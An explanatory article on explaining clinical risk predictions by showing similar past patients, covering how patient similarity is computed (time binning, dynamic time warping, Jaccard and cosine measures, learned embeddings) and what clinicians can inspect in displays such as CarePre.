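# Explaining clinical predictions by similar patients: what clinicians can inspect and where the methods fail

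## What does it mean to explain a prediction by similar patients?

Many hospitals run software that uses a patient's record to estimate how likely a later event is, such as death or transfer to intensive care. Clinicians usually receive the estimate as a number. One way to explain it is to show them a few past patients with similar records and what happened to those patients. Researchers call this a case-based explanation. The idea is older than the neural networks to which they now apply it, and the main argument for it is that doctors often work by recalling earlier patients. But a doctor may not recognise the resemblance that a computer calculates, and many of the method's difficulties stem from this problem.

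### From the record to a risk estimate

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, measurements, treatments and notes. *EviGen* (2026), a paper on generating written rationales for clinical predictions, notes that these records often span years and that some decisions depend on sparse evidence scattered across them. The patient trajectory is the sequence of recorded events and measurements in time order, such as a blood pressure at six in the morning, a lactate result an hour and a half later, and then a nurse's note. The gaps between entries are irregular, and at any given moment most variables have no new value.

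A clinical sequence predictor estimates a later event from a patient's trajectory. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* contrasts sequence models, which also learn from the order of events, with simpler models that use only the patient's state at a single point in time. Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, describe a typical sequence model for ordinary hospital wards. At each new observation, it estimates the probability that the patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Its inputs are 55 structured variables (demographics, vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' documentation) and the hours since admission. Some versions also use up to 360 medical terms that a program extracted from the most recent clinical notes. The team developed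 the model on 284,302 patients in Chicago and tested it on 248,055 in Wisconsin.

Most alarms are false, which is a practical problem for a clinician who is given only a probability. When Kotula and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of observations, their best version caught about 52% of the observations that preceded a deterioration, but only one in eight flagged observations preceded one. Products already cleared for use have similar figures. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a ward score, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that uses decision trees rather than a sequence network to convert 97 variables into a number from 0 to 100. At its high-risk threshold, 14.2% of flagged observations preceded a deterioration. An explanation should help the doctor called to the bedside judge whether this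 patient's alarm is a true one.

Nobody can read the reasons for a prediction directly from the network. Its recurrent layers process the trajectory step by step, updating a list of numbers each time. The model of Kotula and colleagues builds separate lists for the structured data and for the terms from the notes, merges them, and passes the result through a final layer that produces the probability. Each number in the merged list depends on many inputs at many times and need not correspond to anything a clinician would name. This merged list is an embedding, the list of numbers a trained model uses to represent a patient trajectory. Two patients with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same prediction, so a program can search for past patients with similar embeddings. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, observes that models of this kind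 group similar patients as a side effect of training, but that the groups stay hidden from anyone without access to the search index.

### Two displays for one patient

The case library is the store of past patients whose outcomes are known, and the query patient is the one whose prediction needs explaining. A program can use a measure of distance between patients to rank the library by closeness to the query patient. The k closest patients are the nearest neighbours, and a case-based explanation shows some or all of them. In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) describes the method as providing training examples that are similar to the instance, "for some definition of similar". That definition matters because it affects which patients are shown.

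The more common alternative is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the prediction. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. Kotula and colleagues used another, integrated gradients, which moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline to its actual value and averages how strongly the output responds along the way. They summed the scores over 5,000 patients and adjusted for how often each term occurs. The most predictive terms from the notes included "nothing by mouth", chemotherapy, transplanted tissue and dialysis. Attribution also works for individual patients. A worked example in *EviGen* gives a child a probability of 0.84 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and lists a family history of the disorder (+0.36) and birth at 32 weeks (+0.28), with a supporting quotation from the notes.

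An invented patient shows how far apart the two displays are. Suppose a ward model gives a 71-year-old woman, two days after bowel surgery, a 12% risk of deterioration, where the average patient has 2%. Feature attribution would divide the ten-point difference among her inputs: five points for a respiratory rate that has climbed from 16 to 24, three for a rising need for oxygen, two for falling blood pressure, one for age, and one point off for a normal lactate. A case-based explanation of the same 12% might look like this:

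| Past patient | Recorded course up to the matching moment | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 69 | Bowel surgery, day 3; respiratory rate 18 to 26, more oxygen | Intensive care after 7 hours; leak at the surgical join |
| Woman, 74 | Hip repair, day 2; respiratory rate 16 to 23, falling blood pressure | Stayed on the ward; opioid dose reduced |
| Woman, 66 | Bowel surgery, day 2; respiratory rate 17 to 25, normal lactate | Stayed on the ward; treated for pneumonia |
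| Man, 78 | Pneumonia, day 4; respiratory rate 20 to 25, more oxygen | Stayed on the ward; home on day 9 |

The table gives the doctor things to look for, such as a leak or too much opioid, that no list of scores would have suggested. The scores show whether the respiratory rate affected the prediction more than the operation did, which the table does not. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) treats the two kinds of explanation as complementary, one showing which features matter and the other showing which past patients the case resembles.

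### Where the cases enter the calculation

Three quite different arrangements could produce that same table, and its standing as an explanation depends on which of them did.

The simplest case is a model that predicts only from neighbours. If 12 of the 100 closest patients in the library deteriorated, it returns 12%. Showing the neighbours therefore shows the calculation. Dodge considers this one of the few settings in which case-based explanation is sound, meaning that the explanation contains nothing untrue about how the model produced its output. Such models are also rare. He cites 2021 figures from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, in which nearest-neighbour models account for at most 3.3% of submissions.

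Other models compare each patient with prototypes, a small set of representative examples learned during training. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a sequence model of this type and tests it on electrocardiograms and vehicle faults, among other data. The network turns a new sequence into an embedding, scores its similarity to each prototype between 0 and 1, and adds up the scores with learned weights to make a prediction. Every few rounds of training, each prototype is replaced with the embedding of the nearest real training sequence, so that users can be shown an actual record. The prototypes are few enough for an expert to read them all in advance and object to some, which nobody could do with a library of 200,000 patients. In a hypothetical clinical example from Bektaş and Gönen, a patient resembles one prototype with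 short survival and another with moderate survival, and therefore gets an intermediate risk.

In the remaining arrangement, the model is already finished and a separate step searches the library after each prediction, so the retrieved cases are a post hoc explanation. This is the obvious choice for a network like that of Kotula and colleagues, because it requires no retraining. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) describes an example from outside medicine, a tool that fraud analysts at a major Dutch bank tried out. For each alert, the tool retrieves past transactions whose true status the bank knows and plots them around the new one. If many of the closest were false alarms, the analyst has grounds to doubt this alert too. The retrieved cases are evidence about the prediction, but they had no part in producing it, and the model would have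 raised the same alert with an empty library. The problem of faithfulness is how much such cases can still reveal about why the model made the prediction.

Some recent systems fall between these arrangements. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *NECA*, retrieve 100 past intensive-care patients with a similar first six hours, compute what share of them had a given organ problem within 6, 12, 24 and 42 hours, and feed those four shares into an ordinary predictor along with the patient's own data. On one of their two datasets, this raised the average score for predicting neurological events from 0.461 to 0.557, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the authors acknowledge that the way they divided the records could make the results optimistic. Both the neighbours and the patient's own measurements affect the prediction, and the list of neighbours does not show how much each contributed. *Retrieval-Augmented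 Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) gives its model the retrieved patients only as pooled vectors that summarise them. Staff can look up the individual patients offline, but the patients' records, labels and outcomes never enter the model's prompt.

### From case-based reasoning to neural networks

These methods all derive from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that grew out of Roger Schank's work on memory at Yale in the early 1980s. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave the field its standard description, a four-step cycle in which a program retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution for the new problem, revises that solution after testing it, and retains the experience for next time. Their first example is a physician who, while examining a patient, remembers another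 he treated two weeks earlier and uses the same diagnosis and treatment. They add the condition that important symptoms must have prompted the memory, rather than something like the patient's hair colour.

CYRUS, by Janet Kolodner, was arguably the first such program, and it answered questions about the travels and meetings of the US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Within the decade, Phyllis Koton at MIT brought the approach to medicine with CASEY, which diagnosed heart failure by combining past cases with a causal model of the disease. CASEY stored a causal explanation of the diagnosis with every patient and indexed patients mainly by the physiological states for which there was evidence, so two patients with different symptoms could match if the same thing was wrong with their hearts. Unlike programs that matched on surface features, CASEY required someone to write down the medical knowledge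 first.

Once the best predictors became unreadable, researchers began using retrieved cases to support the output of models that did not themselves reason from cases, as Nugent and Cunningham did in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (2005). In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2009), the same two researchers reported that showing only the nearest neighbour had shortcomings, one being that users may not see why the case is relevant. In intensive care, researchers first used similar trajectories to estimate outcomes for groups of patients, then moved to learned embeddings, and have recently begun to supply similar patients to assistants built on language models. *MED-COPILOT* (2026) summarises this line of work and contributes to it.

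Dodge notes that case-based explanation keeps only the retrieving and reusing steps of case-based reasoning. A program like CASEY could adapt an old solution to a new patient, but a clinician given a list of neighbours has to allow for the differences without that help. A neighbour found by embedding also lacks a causal account of why it matches.

### Remembered patients and calculated resemblance

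The main argument for the method is that it resembles how clinicians think. Zheng gives the example of a kidney specialist who sees a rising creatinine level and asks which of her earlier patients with similar illnesses and a similar course developed kidney injury, and why. She can't answer that question from a risk score, but she might be able to from a set of comparable patients with known outcomes.

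Experiments support at least part of this picture. In *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) showed medical residents and general practitioners a series of skin disorders. Participants diagnosed a new case better if they had already seen a similar case than if they had seen a dissimilar case of the same disease, so the benefit did not come merely from having the disease in mind. The effect persisted after two weeks, and it appeared whether participants gave a quick first impression or reasoned through the alternatives. The review *Transforming clinical reasoning* describes pattern recognition from earlier presentations as the strategy that experienced practitioners use most. However, psychologists disagree about what doctors store in memory. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* lists rival proposals,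 including individual past patients, prototypes that average over many patients, and scripts of how a disease unfolds. If doctors rely mainly on prototypes, a display of four individual patients resembles their thinking less than its advocates suppose.

A single case can also influence doctors more than it should. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment in which family-medicine residents practised reading electrocardiograms, each with a short clinical story. When a later test case shared an irrelevant detail with a practice case, such as the patient's job, the residents were more likely to repeat the earlier diagnosis, which was now wrong. In real practice, physicians became about 20% less likely to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat,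 after one of their own patients on the drug bled severely. The change lasted at least a year. Clinicians find cases natural, which is a reason to expect them to understand a display of similar patients, but a poor selection of cases could mislead them.

Which patients count as similar depends on the measure of similarity, and no single measure is correct. The psychologists Murphy and Medin argued in 1985, in a passage quoted in *Respects for Similarity*, that a feature's weight varies with the context and the task, so the question of how similar two things are has no unique answer. Zheng makes this point about patients. For a 75-year-old on diuretics, the past patients most informative about the risk of kidney injury may not be those most informative about heart failure, yet a single embedding combines demographics, laboratory values, drugs, vital signs and notes into one fixed measure of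 similarity. Such a measure could match patients badly. In the ward model of Kotula and colleagues, "nothing by mouth" was among the most predictive terms. A network that gives such a term heavy weight might match a patient fasting for a routine endoscopy with one fasting for emergency surgery, though no doctor would think to compare them.

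## How is the similarity of two patient histories calculated?

To rank past patients by similarity, a program has to reduce each pair of long, irregular records to a single number. This takes several steps, and developers can reasonably make different choices at most of them. *Patient Similarity Analysis with Longitudinal Health Data* (Allam, Dittberner and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 125 papers from 1995 to 2019 and found no consensus on the best method. Researchers were still proposing new measures in 2026.

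### From two records to a ranked list

The developer first decides which stretch of time to compare. If the query patient has been in intensive care for six hours, the program should compare those hours with only the first six hours of past patients' stays, as Wang and colleagues do. Outpatients have no such natural starting point. One solution is to enter each past patient in the library several times, once for every moment when someone might have wanted a prediction, but the same person can then appear more than once among the neighbours.

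Next, the program turns the events in that window into numbers. It usually sorts measurements such as heart rate into time bins and averages each bin. The width of the bins can greatly affect the accuracy of predictions. In *Leveraging Time Series Data in Similarity Based Healthcare Predictive Models*, Morid, Sheng and Abdelrahman (2017) predicted hospital deaths from the nearest neighbours of intensive-care patients, using 36 variables over 48 hours. They scored the predictions with the F-measure, which combines the share of deaths a model correctly predicts with the share of its death predictions that are right. A perfect model scores 1. The score was 0.56 with one-hour bins, 0.66 with two-hour bins, 0.61 with eight-hour bins and 0.19 with a single 48-hour average. Many of the narrowest bins were empty, so the program had to fill them with guesses, while wide bins averaged away important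 changes.

Patient records store diagnoses, procedures and drugs as codes, which developers often merge into broader groups before comparing patients. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jeon, Ko and colleagues, 2026) groups all three types of code. Under its drug grouping, two patients who take different statins match on that drug.

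Numerical values also need a common scale. Suppose two patients differ by 20 in platelet count, which normally lies between 150 and 400, and by 4 in lactate, which is normally below 2. In raw numbers the trivial platelet difference counts five times as much as the alarming lactate difference. The usual remedy is the z-score, which subtracts the average of the variable and divides by its standard deviation:

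z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation puts the features on a common scale. If the standard deviation is 100 for platelets and 2 for lactate, differences of 20 and 4 become 0.2 and 2, and lactate counts ten times as much. This scaling is still a choice of weights, because a difference of one standard deviation in height counts as much as one in blood pressure. Morid and colleagues instead used an algorithm to learn a weight for each feature, and their F-measure for deaths rose from 0.40 to 0.66, a larger gain than they got from filling in missing values.

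After ranking the library by distance, the program keeps the k nearest neighbours. Developers mostly choose k by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best, so k varies with the use. Jeon and colleagues give a language model five similar patients and found that seven made its predictions worse. Wang and colleagues use 100 because they need stable event rates. A doctor could read five records but hardly 100, so the best k for prediction may be a poor choice for explanation.

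### Comparing values hour by hour

The most familiar measure is Euclidean distance. For two series of equal length, q and a, it takes the difference at each time point, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the root:

d(q, a) = √[(q₁ − a₁)² + (q₂ − a₂)² + … + (qₙ − aₙ)²]

Manhattan distance, also known as L1, adds up the absolute differences without squaring them, so a single large gap dominates less. Both compare the first value with the first, the second with the second, and so on. An invented example with lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen, shows the consequence:

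| Patient | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query patient | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Patient A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Patient B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The differences between the query patient and A are 0, 2, 2 and 0, which add up to 4. For B they are 1, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 3, so B is nearer. B is also nearer by Euclidean distance (1.7, compared with 2.8 for A). Yet A had the same rise from 2 to 4 to 6 as the query patient, an hour earlier, while B started higher and rose less.

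Dynamic time warping (DTW), a method from speech recognition, allows for such shifts. It may match one value in the first series with several neighbouring values in the second, or the reverse, as long as it never goes back in time. Among all permitted matchings it finds the one with the smallest total difference. *Early Detection of Multidrug Resistance Using Multivariate Time Series Analysis* (2025) sets out the standard procedure, which fills in a table of running totals. With absolute differences, the rule for the cell in row i and column j is:

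D(i, j) = |qᵢ − aⱼ| + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

Each cell takes the difference between its two values and adds the cheapest total among the cells above it, to its left and diagonally up and to the left. The top-left cell has no predecessor and contains only its own difference. For the query patient and patient A, the table looks like this:

| | A: 2 | A: 4 | A: 6 | A: 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
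| **Query: 2** | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| **Query: 2** | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| **Query: 4** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Query: 6** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom-right cell gives the DTW distance, which is 0 for A. The path of zeros leading to it matches both of the query patient's 2s with A's single 2, the 4s with each other, and the query patient's single 6 with both of A's 6s. Stretching cannot produce an exact match with B, because the query patient's two 2s and single 6 each differ by at least 1 from every value in B's history. B's distance is 3, so A is nearer under DTW.

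This tolerance is useful because patients with the same illness arrive at different stages of it. DTW can also compare series of different lengths, which Euclidean distance cannot. However, it ignores the timing of the deterioration. A patient whose lactate went through 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6 over eight hours also has a DTW distance of 0 from the query patient, although a doctor would be much more worried by the same rise over four hours. Patient A matches the query patient perfectly too, even though A's lactate had levelled off by the last hour and the query patient's was still rising.

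Developers can limit warping by restricting how far apart in time two matched values can be. *Warping and Matching Subsequences Between Time Series* (2025) presents a method that avoids unnecessary warping and also reports, for each segment, how far one series leads or lags behind the other. A display using this method could show the doctor that patient A followed the same course an hour earlier.

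Whether warping helps depends on the data. In the intensive-care experiment by Morid and colleagues, the F-measure for deaths was 0.66 with Manhattan distance, 0.62 with Euclidean distance and 0.59 with DTW. All the series covered the first 48 hours of intensive care, so the hour at which a value changed may have carried information that DTW discarded. DTW is also slow because it fills in a whole table for each variable in each pair of patients.

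### Comparing codes and embeddings

Codes have no magnitude, so a program compares them as sets. Jaccard similarity divides the number of codes that two patients share by the number that either of them has:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the query patient has codes for heart failure, atrial fibrillation, furosemide and warfarin, and a past patient has codes for heart failure, kidney disease and furosemide. They share two of the five distinct codes, so the similarity is 0.4. A clinician can check this by eye, which is rarely possible with the other measures. But the formula ignores order and severity, and it counts only identical codes as shared. Slightly different codes for heart failure therefore don't match unless someone has merged them first.

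*xMICD* (2026) describes two ways to give partial credit when two diagnosis codes are similar but not identical. One treats codes as close if they are near each other in the official hierarchy of diagnosis codes. The other learns a list of numbers for each code from clinical data, so that codes that tend to occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. The two methods can give different results. For example, diabetes and diabetic eye disease may be in different chapters of the hierarchy but often occur in the same patients.

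For embeddings, the most common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Because cosine similarity depends only on direction, the raw lactate values (2, 2, 4, 6) and (4, 4, 8, 12) have a similarity of 1, although the second patient is in far greater danger. This matters less with embeddings, because many programs scale them all to length 1, and cosine similarity and Euclidean distance then rank the library in the same order.

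*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) uses this measure to search clinical notes. A general text model converts each note into an embedding. If a note exceeds the model's limit of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), the program cuts it into pieces and averages their embeddings. The five library patients with the highest cosine similarity become the neighbours. The procedure includes no information about which parts of a note matter to a doctor.

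### Combining different kinds of data

A patient's record contains vital signs, codes, notes and fixed facts such as age, and no single formula suits all of them. *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity* (2026) distinguishes methods that apply one measure to everything from methods that calculate a separate similarity for each type of data and then combine the results. *MED-COPILOT* combines two scores, one for matching keywords such as diagnoses and key treatments and one for the similarity of embeddings. A simulator generated half of the 36,000 cases in its library, so a similar patient shown to a user may not be real.

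Sana, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Similarity Computation for Clinical Decision Support*, combine fixed facts about patients with measurements over time. They first sort 4,418 heart and circulation patients from an American intensive-care database into clusters by age, weight, height, sex, type of admission and medical history. Within the query patient's cluster, they then calculate dynamic time warping (DTW) distances separately for 18 series, including heart rate, blood pressure and glucose. They find the nearest patient for each series and predict the majority diagnosis among those patients. The best version scored 0.858 for coronary artery disease and 0.878 for heart failure on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

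This method predicts reasonably well, but it is an awkward source of cases to show a doctor because matching on the 18 series can produce 18 different people, each of whom resembles the query patient in one respect. Three of the series are equipment settings (two alarm limits and the breathing rate set on the ventilator), so two patients can match because staff set their machines similarly.

In the best version, Sana and colleagues replace each fixed fact about a patient, such as age, with a score for how much more common that value is among patients with the disease than among those without. A 45-year-old and an 85-year-old would get the same score for age if the disease were equally over-represented in both age groups. The measure of similarity therefore depends partly on the outcome, which is built into the scores before the program compares any patients.

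### What the embedding learned to predict

In a trained embedding, the outcome or some other training goal shapes the whole similarity measure. The network's numbers start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them until the network performs its task well. Patients end up close together if treating them alike helps with that task.

*Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases* (Trottet, Allam and colleagues, 2024) describes DAS-Net, a network for arthritis patients. The researchers trained it on records from a Swiss national registry, in which 10,589 patients had enough data. Separate parts of the network process clinical measurements, drugs, patients' own reports and demographics. The network then computes a weighted sum of the results, appends the time until the next visit and predicts the disease activity score at that visit. To find similar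 patients, the researchers compared the embeddings just before the final prediction step by Manhattan distance and kept the 50 nearest entries, a number they chose on validation data.

They tested the neighbours by using the neighbours' average later score as the prediction. For DAS28, the score doctors usually record in rheumatoid arthritis, the mean squared error was 0.966, compared with 1.218 for neighbours found from the raw data and 1.863 for randomly chosen patients. The full network's error was 0.965, so the 50 neighbours predicted later DAS28 scores practically as well.

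Trottet and colleagues also checked what the neighbours had in common, which few studies do. The neighbours matched the patient most closely on disease activity scores, followed by the number of painful joints. They matched worst on height and weight, and their average weight typically differed from the patient's by 12 kg. Men made up 29% of the library and 46% of the neighbours of male patients, so most of a man's neighbours were still women. For one woman whose score was well above average, all the nearest neighbours were women who smoked, but they matched her less closely on rheumatoid factor, an antibody that doctors use in diagnosis. These mismatches are not a fault in a network that learned to predict disease activity, but they make its similarity measure the wrong one for a rheumatologist looking for patients with the same form of the disease.

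Contrastive learning targets similarity more directly. The developer first defines which patients count as similar, and training then pulls their embeddings together and pushes the others apart. *EHR Representation Learning with Multi-Granularity Cauchy-Schwarz Contrastive Learning* (2026) bases the definition on how often medical codes occur in the same patients. For each patient, it keeps a fixed number of the most similar candidates as targets and gives all the others a weight of zero. *OC-Distill* (2026) uses the hierarchy of diagnosis codes and then checks whether the embeddings reflect it. Nearest neighbours had an average diagnosis similarity of 0.251, against 0.200 for random pairs. That difference is statistically solid but small, and a doctor might well not notice it in a single pair. Allam and colleagues describe earlier systems in which doctors defined similarity by labelling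 pairs of patients as similar or not, and an algorithm then adjusted the distance to fit the labels.

A third approach needs no labels, because the network learns to predict what comes next in the record. *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025) trains language models this way on patients' histories. Two patients become similar if their records tend to continue alike. The next entry is often a test or drug that somebody ordered, so similarity also reflects the habits of the staff. *Clin-JEPA* (2026) trains a network to predict the patient's later embedding rather than the next entry. The paper compared intensive-care patients who went on to deteriorate with patients who stayed stable. At admission, the two groups overlapped almost completely in all three networks tested, and the embeddings assigned patients to the right group only 52% to 56% of the time, compared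 with 50% for guessing. In the hours that followed, the embeddings of the deteriorating patients moved in a shared direction, which a search that compares only current embeddings does not use.

A network's training goal can reverse which of two patients it ranks as more similar to a third. For example, a woman with a leak after bowel surgery could be compared with a man who has severe pneumonia and the same risk of death, and with a second woman who is recovering well from the same operation. A network trained to predict death would place the first woman near the man, while one trained to group related diagnoses would probably place her near the second woman. A network trained to predict the next entry in a patient's record could place her near either, depending on whether her next entry is an antibiotic or a routine check.

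### Shared codes against learned embeddings

Embeddings can draw on far more of the record than a count of shared codes, which might help them find more useful patients. Jeon and colleagues compared the two in 2026. Their system, TRACER, uses a language model to predict whether a patient will die or return to hospital within 15 days. The model receives a summary of the patient's history, passages from the notes and five similar patients. They tested three ways of selecting those five: Jaccard similarity over the two most recent visits, Jaccard similarity over the last visit alone, and cosine similarity of whole-history embeddings from StageNet, an older network that models a disease as a series of stages. In the table, macro F1 is the average of the F-measures for the two possible answers, and sensitivity is the share of actual deaths or readmissions that the system correctly predicted.

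| Selection of similar patients | Death: macro F1 | Death: sensitivity | Readmission: macro F1 | Readmission: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, two most recent visits | 0.8830 | 0.7722 | 0.7942 | 0.8752 |
| Jaccard, last visit only | 0.8787 | 0.7646 | 0.7904 | 0.8712 |
| StageNet embedding, whole history | 0.8798 | 0.7696 | 0.7907 | 0.8732 |

Jaccard similarity over two visits performed best on every measure, and the search was about 19% faster than with embeddings. Jeon and colleagues attribute the result to embeddings blurring related conditions. Sepsis and septic shock are close in meaning, but septic shock kills far more often, and Jaccard similarity treats them as different because it counts only exact matches. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

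On macro F1, the winning method leads the embedding by only about 0.003 in both tasks. The test set for predicting death had 1,036 patients, and if about 38% of them died, as in the dataset as a whole, the difference in sensitivity amounts to roughly one more death correctly predicted. For their main results, Jeon and colleagues say only that the standard deviation over three runs was below 0.06, a bound more than fifteen times the gap. It is therefore safer to conclude that a simple count of shared codes did no worse than the embedding.

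The comparison also provides little evidence about long histories. The test patients had on average 1.63 earlier visits in the first task and 1.32 in the second. For at least two thirds of them, the two most recent visits were the whole history, so both methods used the same visits.

Even a large and reliable gain would not prove that the retrieved patients resembled the query patient clinically. The scores measure the language model's final answer, and the retrieved patients are only one of the model's inputs. They could improve that answer merely by having a level of risk close to the query patient's, as the man with pneumonia does for the woman with the leak. It is also uncertain how much similar patients help language models. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* reports the effect named in its title and repeats the experiment with two other search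 methods, in case a weak search was to blame.

To test whether computed similarity matches real resemblance, researchers have to ask clinicians, as Zelina, Řeháček and colleagues (2026) did in *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*. They paired each of ten breast-cancer patients from a Czech hospital with five others. Three oncologists rated the similarity of every pair from 0 to 10 in ten separate categories, because two patients can have the same treatment and nothing else in common. The researchers then checked whether 42 versions of their program, all working from the notes, ranked the five patients in the same order as the oncologists' ratings did. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

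The best versions averaged 0.31 across the categories. One of them reached 0.62 for type of treatment and for family history, but only 0.15 for medication and 0.05 for social history. Age also scored 0.15, because the notes did not mention it. In six of the ten categories, the rankings were mostly random. With only 50 pairs, these figures are rough, but the pattern makes sense because oncologists write their notes mainly to document treatment. The three oncologists also agreed poorly with one another about social history, allergies and side effects, so a program had no settled ranking to match in those categories.

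## What can a clinician inspect in the retrieved cases?

Computed similarity often differs from what a clinician would call similar, so clinicians need to judge the retrieved patients themselves. How well they can do this depends on what the display shows.

### What a display can contain

| Item on display | What a clinician can check with it |
|---|---|
| Aligned timelines | Whether the past patient was at the same stage of illness and getting worse at the same speed |
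| Matching and differing findings | Whether the resemblance involves anything relevant to this risk |
| Treatments given | Whether the past patient's outcome could reflect care that the query patient has not had |
| Outcomes | What went wrong in similar patients, and how often |
| Distance to the query patient | Whether the nearest neighbour is really near |
| The model's earlier predictions for the neighbours | Whether the model has been right about patients like this one |

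Small omissions can make a case hard to judge. In the invented table for the 71-year-old woman after bowel surgery, only one of the four past patients has a lactate result. The doctor can't tell whether the other three had a normal value, a high value or no test at all. Missing treatments can also make a case hard to judge. A past patient may have stayed on the ward because staff gave antibiotics early, and that outcome is not very reassuring if the woman has had none.

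To tell whether a retrieved patient at a distance of 0.4 is really similar, a clinician needs to compare that distance with the distances between ordinary pairs of patients in the library, because even the nearest neighbour of an unusual patient may be far away.

The doctor can check the prediction most directly by comparing the model's predictions for the neighbours with what happened to them. Suppose the model gave the woman's 100 nearest neighbours an average risk of 12%, but only five of them deteriorated. The doctor would have some reason to think that the model overestimates the risk for patients like her. The check is fair only if the developers did not train the model on those 100 patients, since models usually fit their training patients better than new ones.

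Even a display with all six items does not show the distance function. Cohen, McCall-Junkin and Brunson (2024), in *Clinical prediction with localized modeling using similarity-based cohorts*, point out that users can inspect the retrieved patients directly even if the similarity measure is complicated. But those patients do not show why the program chose them or whom it left out. The library might contain 30 more women of the same age who had the same operation, nearly all of whom recovered on the ward. A program could also show only patients whose outcome equals the model's prediction (outcome-matched retrieval), and the doctor could not detect this from the cases alone.

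### CarePre, an early full system

A display can partly make up for this by letting clinicians see how the whole library is distributed and run their own searches. *CarePre* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that does both. The system predicts a patient's next diagnoses with a neural network trained on part of MIMIC, an American intensive-care database, and shows similar patients on the same screen. *CarePre* (Jin, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the same system more fully and involves more doctors.

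Clinicians can select similar patients by dragging across a histogram that shows how many past patients lie at each distance from the current patient, or by searching for patients with particular key events, such as a drug or a diagnosis. By default, the system selects everyone whose normalised distance is below 0.1.

To calculate that distance, CarePre represents each medical event as a list of numbers learned by a neural network, then matches the events in two histories by dynamic time warping. It finds the point in each past history that best corresponds to the query patient's present, and shows events before that point as history and later ones as outcome. The screen spaces events evenly to avoid clutter and prints the actual times as labels, so a doctor has to read the labels to see that one patient declined in a day and another in a month.

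CarePre shows groups of patients in a flow diagram. At each stage, it puts patients with the same event into one block, whose height shows how many there are, and draws lines to the events that followed. If a patient had several events at the same stage, CarePre divides that patient among their blocks, so the number on a block may not be a count of whole people. The doctor can also open the individual histories behind the diagram.

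In one trial session, a heart specialist looked at the ten patients most similar to a patient with a high predicted risk of heart failure. Six of the ten had developed it, and he said the view made him more confident in the prediction. In another session, the network indicated to a lung specialist that heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, had lowered a patient's risk of chronic bronchitis. He knew of no direct effect and wanted more information. He found eight similar patients who had received heparin, none of whom had chronic bronchitis afterwards, while those without heparin did. He took this as confirmation and recalled research on heparin in chronic lung disease. But patients had not received heparin at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The network was also trained on the same database, so its agreement with the similar patients was not independent evidence.

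The 2018 paper reports interviews with three senior physicians, and the 2020 paper reports interviews with seven. The physicians liked comparing similar patients, partly because it gave them examples of treatment. All seven found CarePre more complex than the tools they used at work, and "looks overwhelming" was a common first reaction. Two wanted a printed report so they could click less. The Chinese cardiologists doubted that CarePre would work as well in their own hospitals, where records were mostly free text. One of them, who saw more than 50 patients a day and was sometimes too tired to avoid mistakes, said "I'd love to trust the results" if they came from similar records. Such fatigue is a reason to want the system, but the comment also suggests that a busy doctor might not inspect the cases at all. Jin and colleagues collected opinions after a half-hour demonstration and did not measure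 whether anyone's decisions improved.

### Two designs from 2026

Zheng proposes a display of patient cohorts for foundation models, which developers train once on large numbers of records and then adapt to different predictions. The model would assign each patient a probability of belonging to each of a fixed number of cohorts, each with a clinical label or other explicit identifier. For a new patient, the system would find the nearest past patients, identify their cohorts, and report each cohort's size and how often its members had the outcome. In the paper's example, a bare output of 0.83 becomes a statement that 78% of 412 past patients in the cohort had the outcome within 48 hours. The two figures differ, and a doctor would need to know which one to act on.

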